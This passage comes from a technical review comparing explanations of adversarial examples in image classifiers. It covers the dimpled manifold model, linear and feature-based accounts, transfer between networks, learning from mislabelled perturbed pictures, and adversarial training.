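The table compares the measurements with these predictions, which are in brackets. Lengths are percentages of the ordinary attack's length.

| Quantity | Linear formula | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
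|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the on-manifold part | 1/R² | 8% (7.4%) | 4% (3.2%) | 2% (3.3%) |
| Length of on-manifold attack | R | 364% (368%) | 623% (559%) | 570% (550%) |
| Length of off-manifold attack | 1/√(1 − 1/R²) | 103% (104%) | 101% (102%) | 102% (102%) |

The comparison is approximate because the formulas hold for a single picture, while the published numbers are averages over many. The average of 1/R² is at least as large as 1 divided by the square of the average R, so a perfectly linear score could have an effect somewhat above the predicted value, which fits the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results. The ImageNet effect of 2% is too low for averaging to explain. It might come from some curvature in the score, or from Shamir and colleagues measuring effects at the reconstruction x′ instead of at the picture x.

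The largest discrepancy in length, 623% on CIFAR-10, may come partly from the attack's coarse steps. The on-manifold attack used a step size of 1.2, while its perturbations had an average final length of only 1.87, so it could easily have overshot the boundary.

When Shamir and colleagues removed the on-manifold part of an attack, the rest almost changed the class, as they illustrate with pictures. The linear formulas also fit this observation. In a linear score, the rest keeps 93% to 97% of the attack's effect, so an attack that stops just past the boundary would fall just short of it without the on-manifold part.

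The three rows therefore add little to the measurement of R. If the score is locally linear, they all follow from the angle between the gradient and the tangent plane. Shamir and colleagues rely on local linearity too, stating in an appendix that the classifier is "almost linear" in a small ball around a natural image. A dimpled boundary with a steep vertical slope gives the same predictions as a flat, tilted boundary with the same R, so these results don't distinguish dimples from a linear response. A better test would measure something that R doesn't determine, such as how the height of the boundary varies from picture to picture along the manifold.

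In *Lecture*, a talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, Shamir (2023) said that a new version of the dimpled manifold model also predicts an attack length of about 1, whatever the network or the number of input dimensions. He gave average attack lengths of 1.72 for MNIST, 0.73 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, while the average distance between two pictures rises from 9 to 19 to 132. These attack lengths are similar, but the earlier ones of 1.01, 0.3 and 0.149 differ by a factor of almost seven. Even a roughly constant length wouldn't favour the dimpled manifold model, because Bubeck and colleagues derived one for nearly linear networks with random weights.

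### Artificial data with a known manifold

The 2021 paper also has an experiment that doesn't depend on an autoencoder. Shamir and colleagues generated inputs from 128 random numbers between 0 and 1, and set the class by whether the average of these numbers was below 0.5. A fixed map then turned them into 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. They used three maps:

- The linear map makes each of the 3,072 values a weighted sum of a few of the original numbers.
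- The trigonometric map also passes each value through a sine wave with its own frequency and phase.
- The polynomial map uses Chebyshev polynomials, which oscillate between fixed limits, instead of sine waves.

They trained fully connected networks on these data and took a single PGD step from each of 100 new inputs. They repeated this with three random initialisations.

| Map | Accuracy | R |
|---|---|---|
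| Linear | 97% | 1.0001 |
| Trigonometric | 94% | 32.77 |
| Polynomial | 93% | 18.11 |
| Random vectors, for comparison | – | 4.9 |

The trigonometric and polynomial results are much more striking than those on photographs. An R of 32.77 means that only 0.09% of the step's squared length lies in the tangent plane, compared with 4.2% for a random vector. Random weights left over from the start of training would give an R near 4.9, so they can't explain this alone. Training must have made the score much flatter along the manifold than across it.

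Shamir and colleagues attribute this to dimples, which the network needs when no simple boundary separates the classes on a curved manifold. Dimples formed in their later simulations with a flat sheet, which makes the idea more plausible.

But a classifier can have a very high R without dimples. A tilted classifier of the kind Tanay and Griffin describe has a flat boundary, and with a deviation angle of 89° its R is 57 on data that vary only along the line between the centroids.

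A curved manifold can produce a high R even without a tilt. Suppose the inputs lie on a wavy curve in two dimensions, with horizontal position u and height sin(10πu). Class A occupies the part from u = 1 to u = 3, and class B the part from −3 to −1. The centroids are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the nearest-centroid classifier has a vertical boundary at u = 0 and classifies every point correctly. Attacks on it are horizontal, parallel to the line between the centroids. But the curve is nearly vertical almost everywhere, so the average R is about 20, compared with 1.4 from the √(n/k) rule for random vectors.

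Something like this may happen with the trigonometric map. Low-frequency values still change fairly steadily with the original numbers, so a network could use them to recognise the class. High-frequency values change fastest along the manifold, so they largely determine which way the tangent plane points. A network that relied on the low-frequency values would have gradients nearly perpendicular to that plane. Shamir and colleagues don't report which values their networks relied on, so this is a conjecture, and dimples remain a reasonable alternative.

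The linear map left 2,944 directions in which the data never varied, but its R of 1.0001 shows that the attacks hardly used them. This is an exception to Shamir's broader claim about networks and extra dimensions in the Heidelberg talk: "If they have them, they use them".

Shamir and colleagues also checked whether attacks on the trigonometric data lead to a nearby example of the other class. In one trained network, the average attack was 0.55 long, while the two closest examples in a sample of 300 were 25.39 apart. The attacks are therefore too short to reach another example, but they could still move toward a centroid, because centroids can be much closer together than examples. With the linear map, for instance, two random examples are typically about 13 apart, while the class centroids are only about 2.3 apart.

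### The tangent plane and the line to another centroid

An attack can be perpendicular to the manifold and still point straight at another class. Suppose that all pictures lie on a circle of radius 1, with class A on the quarter of the circle around its rightmost point and class B on the quarter around its leftmost point. The centroids of A and B lie inside the circle, 0.9 to the right and left of its centre. At the rightmost point, the circle runs vertically and the line to B's centroid is horizontal, so an attack aimed at that centroid is perpendicular to the manifold.

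The tangent plane at x describes only the natural images that small changes to x can produce. Images of another class are usually far away, and the manifold may curve away from the plane long before it reaches them. The average of that class's images also doesn't have to lie on the manifold.

On a flat manifold, perpendicularity is a valid objection to the centroid account. The centroids of both classes lie in the same plane as the data, as does the line between them, so a perpendicular attack can't be parallel to that line. The objection applies to the simulations with a flat sheet, where the attacks clearly don't go toward the other centroid.

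To test the centroid claim on photographs, Shamir and colleagues would also need to calculate R for the line between the class centroids. If that line had an R of 1.5, it would make an angle of about 48° with the tangent plane, while a CIFAR-10 attack with an R of 5.59 makes an angle of about 80°. The attack would then have to point at least 32° away from the line. If the line also had an R near 5.6, the norm ratio would not be evidence against the centroid claim. Shamir and colleagues report neither the line's R nor the angle between the attacks and the line.

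Perpendicularity in pixel space is also irrelevant to the version of the centroid claim about a network's internal representations. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (Drenkow, 2022) bases its detection method on this version, in which a perturbation moves a picture's representation away from the prototype of its true class and toward the prototype of a wrong one. Su and colleagues' measurements of "cluster leaping" support this for the last layer of the networks they trained.

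Kilcher challenged the 2021 experiments soon after they appeared. In his video about the paper by Shamir and colleagues, he discusses the experimental evidence for almost ten minutes, starting at 1:00:40, and at 1:10:25 he turns to the question "Is Goodfellow's claim debunked?" The video's description doesn't summarise his objections. It links to replication code, a notebook called *dimple_test.ipynb* (2021) that he created the day before he published the video. The name suggests a test for dimples, but neither it nor the description shows what he measured or found, so the notebook can't count as evidence for or against the model. The 2022 revision by Shamir and colleagues doesn't mention Kilcher, omits the experiment with the three maps, and moves the measurements on natural images to an appendix.

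### Why the perturbation doesn't look like the target class

Shamir also argues against the centroid account from how the perturbations look. In the Heidelberg talk, he showed a cat that a network classified as guacamole and a pig that it classified as an airliner. Guacamole is green, but the perturbation added no green to the cat, and the one added to the pig had no wings or tail. He concluded that the attack doesn't move toward images of the other class. In the abstract of his MIT talk, *A New Theory of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, he also notes that the change from cat to car "does not look like a car at all".

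This is a good argument against the claim that a perturbation points from one class average to another in pixel space. The difference between two blurred averages should consist of broad patches of colour, and it should be the same for every cat. An L-infinity attack would make all the changes equally large, but neighbouring pixels would still mostly change in the same direction, so the result wouldn't look like static.

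The argument is weaker against the linear account, which doesn't predict that a perturbation will resemble anything. The perturbations of Tanay and Griffin's overfitted linear classifier also looked like static.

According to the feature-scaling account, a perturbation can move a picture toward another class in the features that matter to the network without looking like that class. People recognise guacamole by features such as its colour, which differ over large distances in pixel space, but the shortest attack changes features that differ over small distances. In the shape and texture example, crossing the boundary takes a change of about 0.1 in texture but less than 0.0001 in shape.

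The reply requires photographs to vary slightly in the directions the attack uses, and the autoencoder's errors suggest that they do. On CIFAR-10, a photograph and its reconstruction are 7.88 apart on average. If this difference were spread evenly over the 2,944 directions perpendicular to the tangent plane, it would be about 0.15 in each direction, half the length of an average attack. Many directions the experiment counts as off-manifold may therefore contain real variation that the autoencoder discards, and some of it could help predict the class.

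That calculation depends on which of the published reconstruction errors is right. Shamir and colleagues also report a mean squared error of 0.0001 for the same autoencoder, which would mean an average distance of about 0.55. The larger distance is more plausible for such strong compression. Melamed and colleagues found that even 216 directions leave out 5% of CIFAR-10's variance, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 3.

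In the 2022 revision, Shamir and colleagues associate off-manifold dimensions with the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, and say the two accounts can be complementary. This works only if "off-manifold" means outside the autoencoder's approximation, rather than in directions in which natural images never vary.

Shamir and colleagues also found that the small on-manifold part of a perturbation often resembles the target class. When an attack changed an 8 to a 2, this part darkened the strokes that close the two loops of the 8. When another changed an airplane to a ship, it turned the grass blue like the sea. Attacks confined to the tangent plane were longer and had clearer effects, such as adding a circle to a 7 so that it looked like a 9. On ImageNet, even these attacks were too small to visibly change the picture.

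These examples suggest that a perturbation can have a component toward another class even if most of it looks like noise. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) describes a similar contrast in feature attributions, which map how much each pixel contributes to a network's answer. Their components in the tangent plane looked meaningful to people, while the perpendicular ones looked like random noise.

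However, the resemblance is partly a matter of interpretation. Shamir and colleagues amplified the perturbations to the full brightness range to make them visible. They describe some of the on-manifold changes to aeroplanes as shaped and coloured like birds, although the autoencoder that defined the tangent plane was trained only on images of aeroplanes and cars.

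## Why perturbations fool other networks and can teach a new one

Transfer and learning from wrong labels both suggest that perturbations contain information about the data. The explanations differ on what that information is and where it comes from.

### Shared mistakes

Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool just one of their twelve maxout networks. The averaged prediction of all twelve was still wrong on 87.9% of these digits, compared with 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve.

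An attack can transfer between two networks even when their gradients point in quite different directions. Suppose that both networks have nearly linear scores and that φ is the angle between their gradients. An attack of length L on one network then moves the picture a distance L cos φ toward the other's boundary. On CIFAR-10, a length of about 0.3 can be enough to change the class, but some transfer experiments allow 2.5. At that length, the attack can cross the other network's boundary if cos φ is more than 0.12, which allows the gradients to be up to 83° apart. Unrelated gradients would usually not be enough, because unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions have a typical cosine of only 0.018.

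Linearity alone doesn't give networks related gradients. Two networks with independent random weights are both nearly linear, but an attack on one points in a direction almost irrelevant to the other. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore also hypothesized that trained networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. Different subsets of the data produce roughly the same linear classifier, so networks trained on them would share weaknesses. This would also explain why networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong class.

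"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) tested whether different models make the same mistakes on adversarial examples. It altered digits to fool a deep maxout network, then showed them to a shallow softmax model and an RBF network. When the softmax model also misclassified a digit that had fooled the maxout network, it chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Over all the digits that fooled the maxout network, the rates were 54.6% and 16.0%, but these mostly reflect the models' different error rates.

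Choosing at random among nine wrong digits would give 11% agreement. That baseline is too low, because almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a 4 for a 9 than for a 0. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax model 53.6% of the time, although it was supposed to be the nonlinear exception. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network has a strong linear component, but much of the agreement may come from the shapes of the digits rather than linearity. The higher agreement between the maxout and softmax models is better evidence for the linear explanation, and Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer.

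### Which accounts predict transfer

The centroid account predicts that perturbations transfer between networks, and it needs no extra assumption because class averages are properties of the data. Two large collections of cat pictures have nearly the same average, so networks that compare pictures with class averages are vulnerable in the same directions. The feature-scaling account also predicts transfer if networks trained on similar pictures learn the same small features. Tanay and Griffin's tilted-boundary account predicts it only when the tilt improves accuracy on new pictures. If steep gradients come from leftover initial weights, as in the theorem of Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, attacks shouldn't transfer between networks that started from different random weights.

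The dimpled manifold model explains why every network is vulnerable, but it explains less well why one perturbation fools several. Shamir and colleagues argue that the boundaries of different networks almost coincide with the image manifold, and that training tends to find the same best boundary from any starting point. But a boundary that passes below the cats and above the guacamoles has an equally good mirror image, which passes above the cats and below the guacamoles. Moving a cat down would fool a network with the first boundary and make a network with the second more confident that it is a cat. Real images also have thousands of off-manifold directions, and the outputs of two networks could change steeply along unrelated ones. The model needs a reason for different networks to use the same directions and put the classes on the same sides. Faint variation that helps predict the class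 would provide one, but the explanation would then rely on the feature-scaling account.

### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested directly whether perturbations contain useful information:

1. They trained a network on ordinary pictures.
2. They chose a target class for each training picture and perturbed the picture slightly until the network assigned it to that class.
3. They gave the perturbed picture the target class as its new label.
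4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and tested it on unmodified pictures with their correct labels.

In the random-target version, they drew each target class at random. In the fixed-target version, the original class determined the target, so, for example, every bird became a "cat" and every cat became a "deer". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on clean pictures. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet sorted into a few broad classes.

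| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target version | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target version | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is more surprising because the visible content of those pictures consistently predicts the wrong label. A network that learned only from visible content would classify clean cats as deer and get almost nothing right.

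Ilyas and colleagues explain the result with non-robust features, which predict the class but which a small perturbation can reverse. A bird perturbed to become a "cat" keeps the robust features of a bird but gains the non-robust features of a cat. The new network can learn from both sets of features. On a clean image of a cat, the non-robust features indicate "cat" and the robust ones indicate "deer". The network's accuracy of 43.7% implies that it often follows the non-robust features.

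The random-target version is weaker evidence, as Gabriel Goh pointed out in a discussion of the paper in the online journal *Distill*. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) illustrate his point with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attack that can change the feature by only 0.1 can't reverse it, so the feature is robust. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with them, but the attack adds 0.1 to its value in every picture labelled "cat" and subtracts 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog". A network can learn from the faint correlation this creates, even though the feature is robust. The same change doesn't help in the fixed-target version, because a dog labelled "cat" still has a value of −0.9.

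Engstrom and colleagues also use the fixed-target version to defend their broad definition of non-robust features. The definition covers even a tilted classifier with one useful and one useless coordinate. An attack on this classifier changes only the useless coordinate and leaves the useful one paired with the wrong label. A new network trained on these examples should learn the useful coordinate backwards and fail on clean inputs, but the networks trained on CIFAR-10 didn't fail.

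To connect this experiment to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on fixed-target pictures made with a ResNet-50. The kinds that scored higher on clean pictures were also the kinds that, when trained normally, were fooled more often by attacks made on the ResNet-50. We would expect this if the networks shared non-robust features, but five data points can't rule out other reasons why some designs behave more like a ResNet-50.

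### The shifted manifold

Shamir and colleagues explain the fixed-target result without assuming that perturbations contain features of the target class. Consider only the boundary between "cat" and everything else, and measure height from the image manifold. In the original network, the boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the birds. The attack moves each picture 2ε, which puts it ε beyond the boundary:

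| Picture | Height before attack | Height after attack | New label | Height of the new boundary here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | −2ε | deer | −ε |
| Bird | 0 | +2ε | cat | +ε |

The perturbed pictures form a new, warped manifold. Training on it places the new boundary ε above the former cats, now labeled "deer", and ε below the former birds, now labeled "cat". The original boundary was at these same heights, so a clean cat at height 0 is above the new boundary, and the network correctly calls it a cat.

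In this account, the direction in which the attack shifts a picture indicates its class, because among these pictures only cats move down and only birds move up. A picture's height before the attack contains no information about its class. The new network can reconstruct the original boundary from the shifts.

But other boundaries fit the perturbed pictures too. The network could ignore height and learn that everything that looks like a bird is a "cat". Shamir and colleagues don't explain why training should prefer the original boundary to this simpler rule. They also expect the new network to be about as accurate as the original, but on CIFAR-10 the original network's accuracy was 95.3% and the new one's was 43.7%. Perhaps the new network learns some of both rules.

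Eric Wallace suggested in the *Distill* discussion that the new network is copying the old one, a process called distillation. The old network assigns every perturbed picture to its new class, so the labels all match the old network's predictions. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network can't simply be recovering the old weights, because the experiment works across different network designs. They said that copying features instead would amount to their own hypothesis, because a network that copied useless features would fail on clean pictures. Their reply doesn't exclude the shifted manifold, in which height is useless for recognising a clean cat but a copied boundary still classifies the cat correctly.

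### Perturbations as sums of training pictures

The linear and centroid accounts suggest a simpler way for a new network to learn from perturbations. Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the old classifier is linear. The attack then adds the same vector to every picture with the target label +1 and subtracts it from every picture with the target label −1. A new linear classifier can learn this vector, which is also the direction the old classifier used to separate the classes.

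A rough calculation shows how such a small vector can outweigh whole pictures. It uses 50,000 pictures of length 28, about as many as in the CIFAR-10 training set, with random target labels and perturbations of length 0.5. When each perturbed picture is multiplied by its label and the results are added up, the original pictures mostly cancel, leaving a sum about √50,000 × 28 ≈ 6,300 long. The perturbations all add up in the same direction, to a length of 25,000, which is about four times as much even though each perturbation is less than 2% as long as its picture.

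Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. Its hidden units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a factor γ between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. The N training pictures xₙ have labels yₙ of +1 or −1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Under these conditions, a theorem by Frei and colleagues implies that a network trained for long enough makes the same decisions as the linear score

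f(z) = λ₁y₁(x₁ · z) + … + λ_N y_N(x_N · z),

where every λₙ is positive. The gradient of this score is v = λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λ_N y_N x_N, so the best attack of length ε toward a target label t is

δ = tε v/‖v‖.

The perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. If the weights λₙ are equal and the classes are the same size, the perturbation is parallel to the line between the class centroids.

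Now train a new network on the perturbed pictures, with target labels tₙ. If these pictures are still nearly perpendicular, the new network makes the same decisions as the score

(λ′₁t₁(x₁ · z) + … + λ′_N t_N(x_N · z)) / (λ′₁ + … + λ′_N) + ε f(z)/‖v‖,

where the λ′ₙ are new positive weights. The fraction with the λ′ₙ is the effect of the wrong labels. The rest is the old network's score times a positive constant, so the two networks agree wherever this part is larger.

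Kumano and colleagues prove that with random target labels, the networks agree on an input with probability at least 99.99% as the numbers of training pictures and dimensions grow. The exceptions are inputs that closely match a few training pictures and have little in common with the rest. The proof also assumes that certain sums over the training pictures don't cancel too much. For an input weakly related to all N training pictures, the old network's score outweighs the wrong labels by a factor of order √N, or about 100 for 10,000 pictures.

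The perturbations can also be added to random noise instead of photographs. This removes accidental clues, such as a horse in the background of a frog picture labelled "horse". A new network trained only on this perturbed noise can still classify natural pictures accurately.

The mathematics assumes much simpler data than CIFAR-10. If the pictures have equal lengths, it requires the cosine between any two to be at most γ³/(3N), which is less than 1/3,000 for 1,000 pictures. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures in only 3,072 dimensions, so they can't all be nearly perpendicular.

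The fixed-target version is also harder to explain this way. With two classes, every label is reversed, so the wrong labels consistently push the new network toward the opposite of the old classifier. Under the formula with equal weights, the new network gets clean pictures right only if the perturbations are longer than half the distance between the class centroids. A perturbation of length 0.5 would be long enough only if the centroids differed by less than about five brightness steps at a typical coordinate. Kumano and colleagues treat reversed labels separately, also assuming that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features.

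*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) gives another reason to doubt a purely linear account. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on many different pictures. In a linear classifier, the best attack toward a given class is already universal, so if networks behaved linearly, a new network should learn as well from universal perturbations as from ordinary ones. In the wrong-label experiment, training on universal perturbations gave a best accuracy of 23.2%, compared with 74.5% for perturbations made separately for each picture. Much of what the new network learns seems to depend on the picture. Another possible explanation is that a network trained on a few repeated patterns learns to recognise only those exact patterns.

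### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations meant to contain no features of the target class. He trained one ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more from different random starting weights. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the attacked network's loss for the target class, but Nakkiran's lowers the sum of that loss and the other ten networks' average loss for the correct class. The resulting perturbation should fool the attacked network and leave the other ten unaffected.

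He then tried the perturbations on a freshly trained network and repeated the fixed-target experiment, relabelling each class as the next one in the list. The last two columns show how often the network trained on the perturbed pictures gave clean pictures their correct label or the next label in the list.

| Perturbations | Fool the attacked network | Fool a fresh network | Correct label | Next label |
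|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity limit 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity limit 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 limit 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 limit 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fooled the attacked network but rarely fooled others. The network trained on the perturbed images learned to match their visible content to the shifted labels. He concluded that adversarial examples can be "features" or "bugs", depending on how one looks for them.

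His perturbations may still contain some features. Part of his attack makes the ten other networks more confident in the correct class, so it may strengthen that class's non-robust features. A bird labelled "cat" would then have extra bird features, which would help teach the new network to call birds "cats". But this doesn't affect his main finding that an attack can succeed without transferring.

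Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Ilyas and colleagues had already cited Nakkiran's construction in a footnote. If some adversarial examples come from useful features, fixing the bugs won't remove them all. Engstrom and colleagues also saw the result as support for their account of transfer, because the same perturbations failed both to transfer to other networks and to teach a new one.

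They also said that networks trained on their own fixed-target pictures relied more on non-robust features than on robust ones. Nakkiran's results with ordinary PGD are mixed. Correct labels were more common than shifted ones under the L2 limit, but shifted labels were clearly more common under the L-infinity limit.

Nakkiran's result is also a problem for the shifted-manifold explanation. His perturbations move images across the attacked network's boundary, so a new network trained on them could in principle reconstruct that boundary, but his didn't. Nakkiran thought of an ordinary attack as having an on-manifold part that contains features and a random off-manifold part, and he intended his attack to use only the off-manifold part. If it did, off-manifold shifts alone are not enough to teach a network. He didn't measure the angle between his perturbations and the manifold, so this remains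 an interpretation.

Nakkiran also built a data set, "adversarial squares", that has no small predictive features for an attacker to exploit. Each picture is all black or all white, with values near −1 or +1, a little pixel noise and a 10% chance of a wrong label. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every value. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 were enough to fool it on almost every test picture. This experiment closely resembles Tanay and Griffin's with noisy half-black and half-white pictures, and it shows a deep network becoming fragile through overfitting.

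### Are non-robust features real?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They tested the features in self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from pictures without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts. Non-robust features that worked well with labels did poorly in contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models, while robust features remained useful. The researchers therefore call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts".

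This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues more than it refutes it, because they defined usefulness as correlation with the label. A faint texture can predict a label without helping a network fill in missing parts of a picture. A second finding challenges their claim more strongly. Self-supervised networks trained on robust features were still largely vulnerable to AutoAttack, so choosing the right features in the training data may not be enough to make every kind of network robust.

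*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes that perturbations change features people also use, disputing the view that the useful part of a perturbation is incomprehensible to people. It suggests that attacks transfer because perturbations from different networks change some of the same features. On this view, wrongly labelled pictures can teach a new network because their perturbations contain recognisable features of the labelled class. This fits the examples in which the on-manifold part of an attack resembled the target class, but it is offered only as a partial explanation.

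*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the two kinds of adversarial example and uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for those that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without adding or removing features of the data. Averages over all successful attacks may therefore mix examples with different causes.

### Interference between features

Stevinson and colleagues attribute transfer to interference between features that share directions within a layer, an arrangement called superposition.

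The first experiment used an artificial task in which the correct answer is always known. Each input is a list of numbers split into k groups of equal size, one per class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. A small network compresses the list to m dimensions, with m smaller than k, and then computes a score for each class. After an attack, the experimenter can add up the groups again to check that the correct class hasn't changed.

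Let vᵢ be the direction in the compressed layer that represents the inputs of class i. In their linear version of the network, the best L2 attack from class a to class b changes each input of class i in proportion to

vᵢ · (v_b − v_a).

Suppose seven classes share two dimensions, with directions of equal length spaced evenly around a circle, about 51° apart. An attack from class 1 to its neighbour, class 2, raises each input of class 2 by 0.38 units, but it raises each input of class 3, on the far side of class 2, by 0.85. The inputs that change most belong to neither the correct class nor the target class, which is why the perturbation looks arbitrary.

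The attacks PGD found closely matched the theoretical optimum, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples.

Stevinson and colleagues then varied how the inputs occurred together and measured transfer between networks with seven classes and two dimensions. With independent inputs, networks from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 18% of attacks transferred. Linking the classes in pairs raised this to 32%. When all the classes followed a common cyclic pattern, the networks arranged them almost identically and 94% of attacks transferred. On this account, attacks transfer because the data lead different networks to the same overlaps, even though the inputs an attack changes may be irrelevant to the target class.

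To test the idea on photographs, the researchers trained vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a set of small patches, on CIFAR-10 from five random starts. They froze each network and replaced its output layer with one that compressed its representation into 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions before scoring the ten classes. With fewer dimensions, the networks were less robust relative to their clean accuracy, and attacks transferred more often. The networks also arranged the classes in similar ways, often with cats close to dogs.

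But the compression was artificial, and it reduced clean accuracy from 81% with ten dimensions to 54% with two. Crowded classes are easier to confuse by any means, so the increased transfer may not come from shared interference. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the attacked pictures to the original, uncompressed networks, the scores shifted in a similar pattern but the classifications didn't change. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have more than enough dimensions for ten classes, so superposition would have to involve the many smaller features inside them, which nobody has fully identified.

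Stevinson and colleagues also found that superposition isn't necessary for adversarial examples. They trained a network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. The network represented its features at right angles, without superposition, but small perturbations could still disrupt the waves it used for the calculation. None of these attacks transferred to networks that had learned waves of different frequencies.

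## What changes when a network is trained on adversarial examples

The accounts also differ on how a network should change internally when it is trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This method, called adversarial training, is the main defence against adversarial examples, and it is also a way to test the accounts.

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss J(θ, x, y) over the training pictures. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the limit ε:

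minimise over θ the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used the standard procedure:

1. Run PGD against the current network to find a perturbation of each training picture that raises the loss as far as possible.
2. Keep the correct labels, and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures.
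3. Repeat with fresh attacks, because the old ones may not work on the changed network.

PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, so the network learns to resist the attacks it meets, and a stronger attack may still succeed.

### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST in 2014 with a loss that gave equal weight to clean digits and FGSM examples. This cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence on the adversarial examples it misclassified was still 81.4%.

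Adversarial training also reduced the error rate on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, overfitted slightly without adversarial training and had an error rate of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error rate averaged 0.782% over five runs.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training pictures, especially on MNIST, but reduced it on full data sets. The improvement with few pictures fits Tanay and Griffin's view that some vulnerability comes from overfitting. The drop on full data sets suggests that robust networks also lose something useful.

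### Smaller gradients

For logistic regression with labels y of +1 or −1, the worst attack lowers the correct-side score y(w · x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b))).

Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss and pushes the weights toward zero with the same strength however confident the classifier is. In adversarial training, the penalty is inside the logarithm and fades once the classifier is confident enough. For example, if the score is 10 and the attack can lower it by 3, leaving 7, the pressure to shrink the weights is about 0.1% of its maximum.

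L1 weight decay overestimates what an attacker can do to a deep network. The maxout networks trained well on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25, but L1 decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left their error rate above 5% on the training digits. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but brought no benefit.

In the linear account, an attack on a nearly linear network raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁. Training should therefore shrink the gradient, or bend the score so that the gradient at the picture poorly predicts changes along the rest of the path. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved a related result for deep networks in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. One form of adversarial training, which penalises the difference between the logits of clean and perturbed pictures, is equivalent to penalising an operator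 norm at the training data. An operator norm is the largest factor by which a linear map can stretch a vector.

Smaller gradients are not evidence for the linear explanation over the others, because the output of any network that resists perturbations of a given size must change less within that size, whatever made the network vulnerable before. The direction of the gradient is more informative about which explanation is right.

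### Which features keep their weight

The feature-scaling account predicts that weight moves away from features that differ over small distances. In a linear classifier, suppose that training increases the size of the weight on pixel i by a small amount t. The average correct-side score rises by up to t|E[y · xᵢ]|, but the attacker can now lower it by a further tε. The increase is therefore worthwhile only if, roughly,

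|E[y · xᵢ]| > ε.

If the two classes are equally common, the left side is half the difference between the pixel's average values in the two classes. At ε = 0.2, a pixel should therefore keep its weight only if those averages differ by more than 40% of the range from black to white.

Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on linear classifiers that distinguish the digits 5 and 7. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. They also trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few enough pixels, these were more robust than the adversarially trained classifier. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

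This is good evidence for feature scaling in a linear classifier, because removing the weak pixels was enough to make it robust. But Tsipras and colleagues note that some weak correlations may arise by chance in a finite training set, and giving weight to those would be overfitting.

The published numbers for this experiment may contain errors. The L1 norm of the weights reportedly fell from 41.08 to 13.69, but the same table also lists 13.69 as an accuracy. The adversarially trained classifier's reported test accuracy is 70.05% on clean digits and 74.65% under attack, but accuracy cannot be higher under attack if the attacker can leave a digit unchanged.

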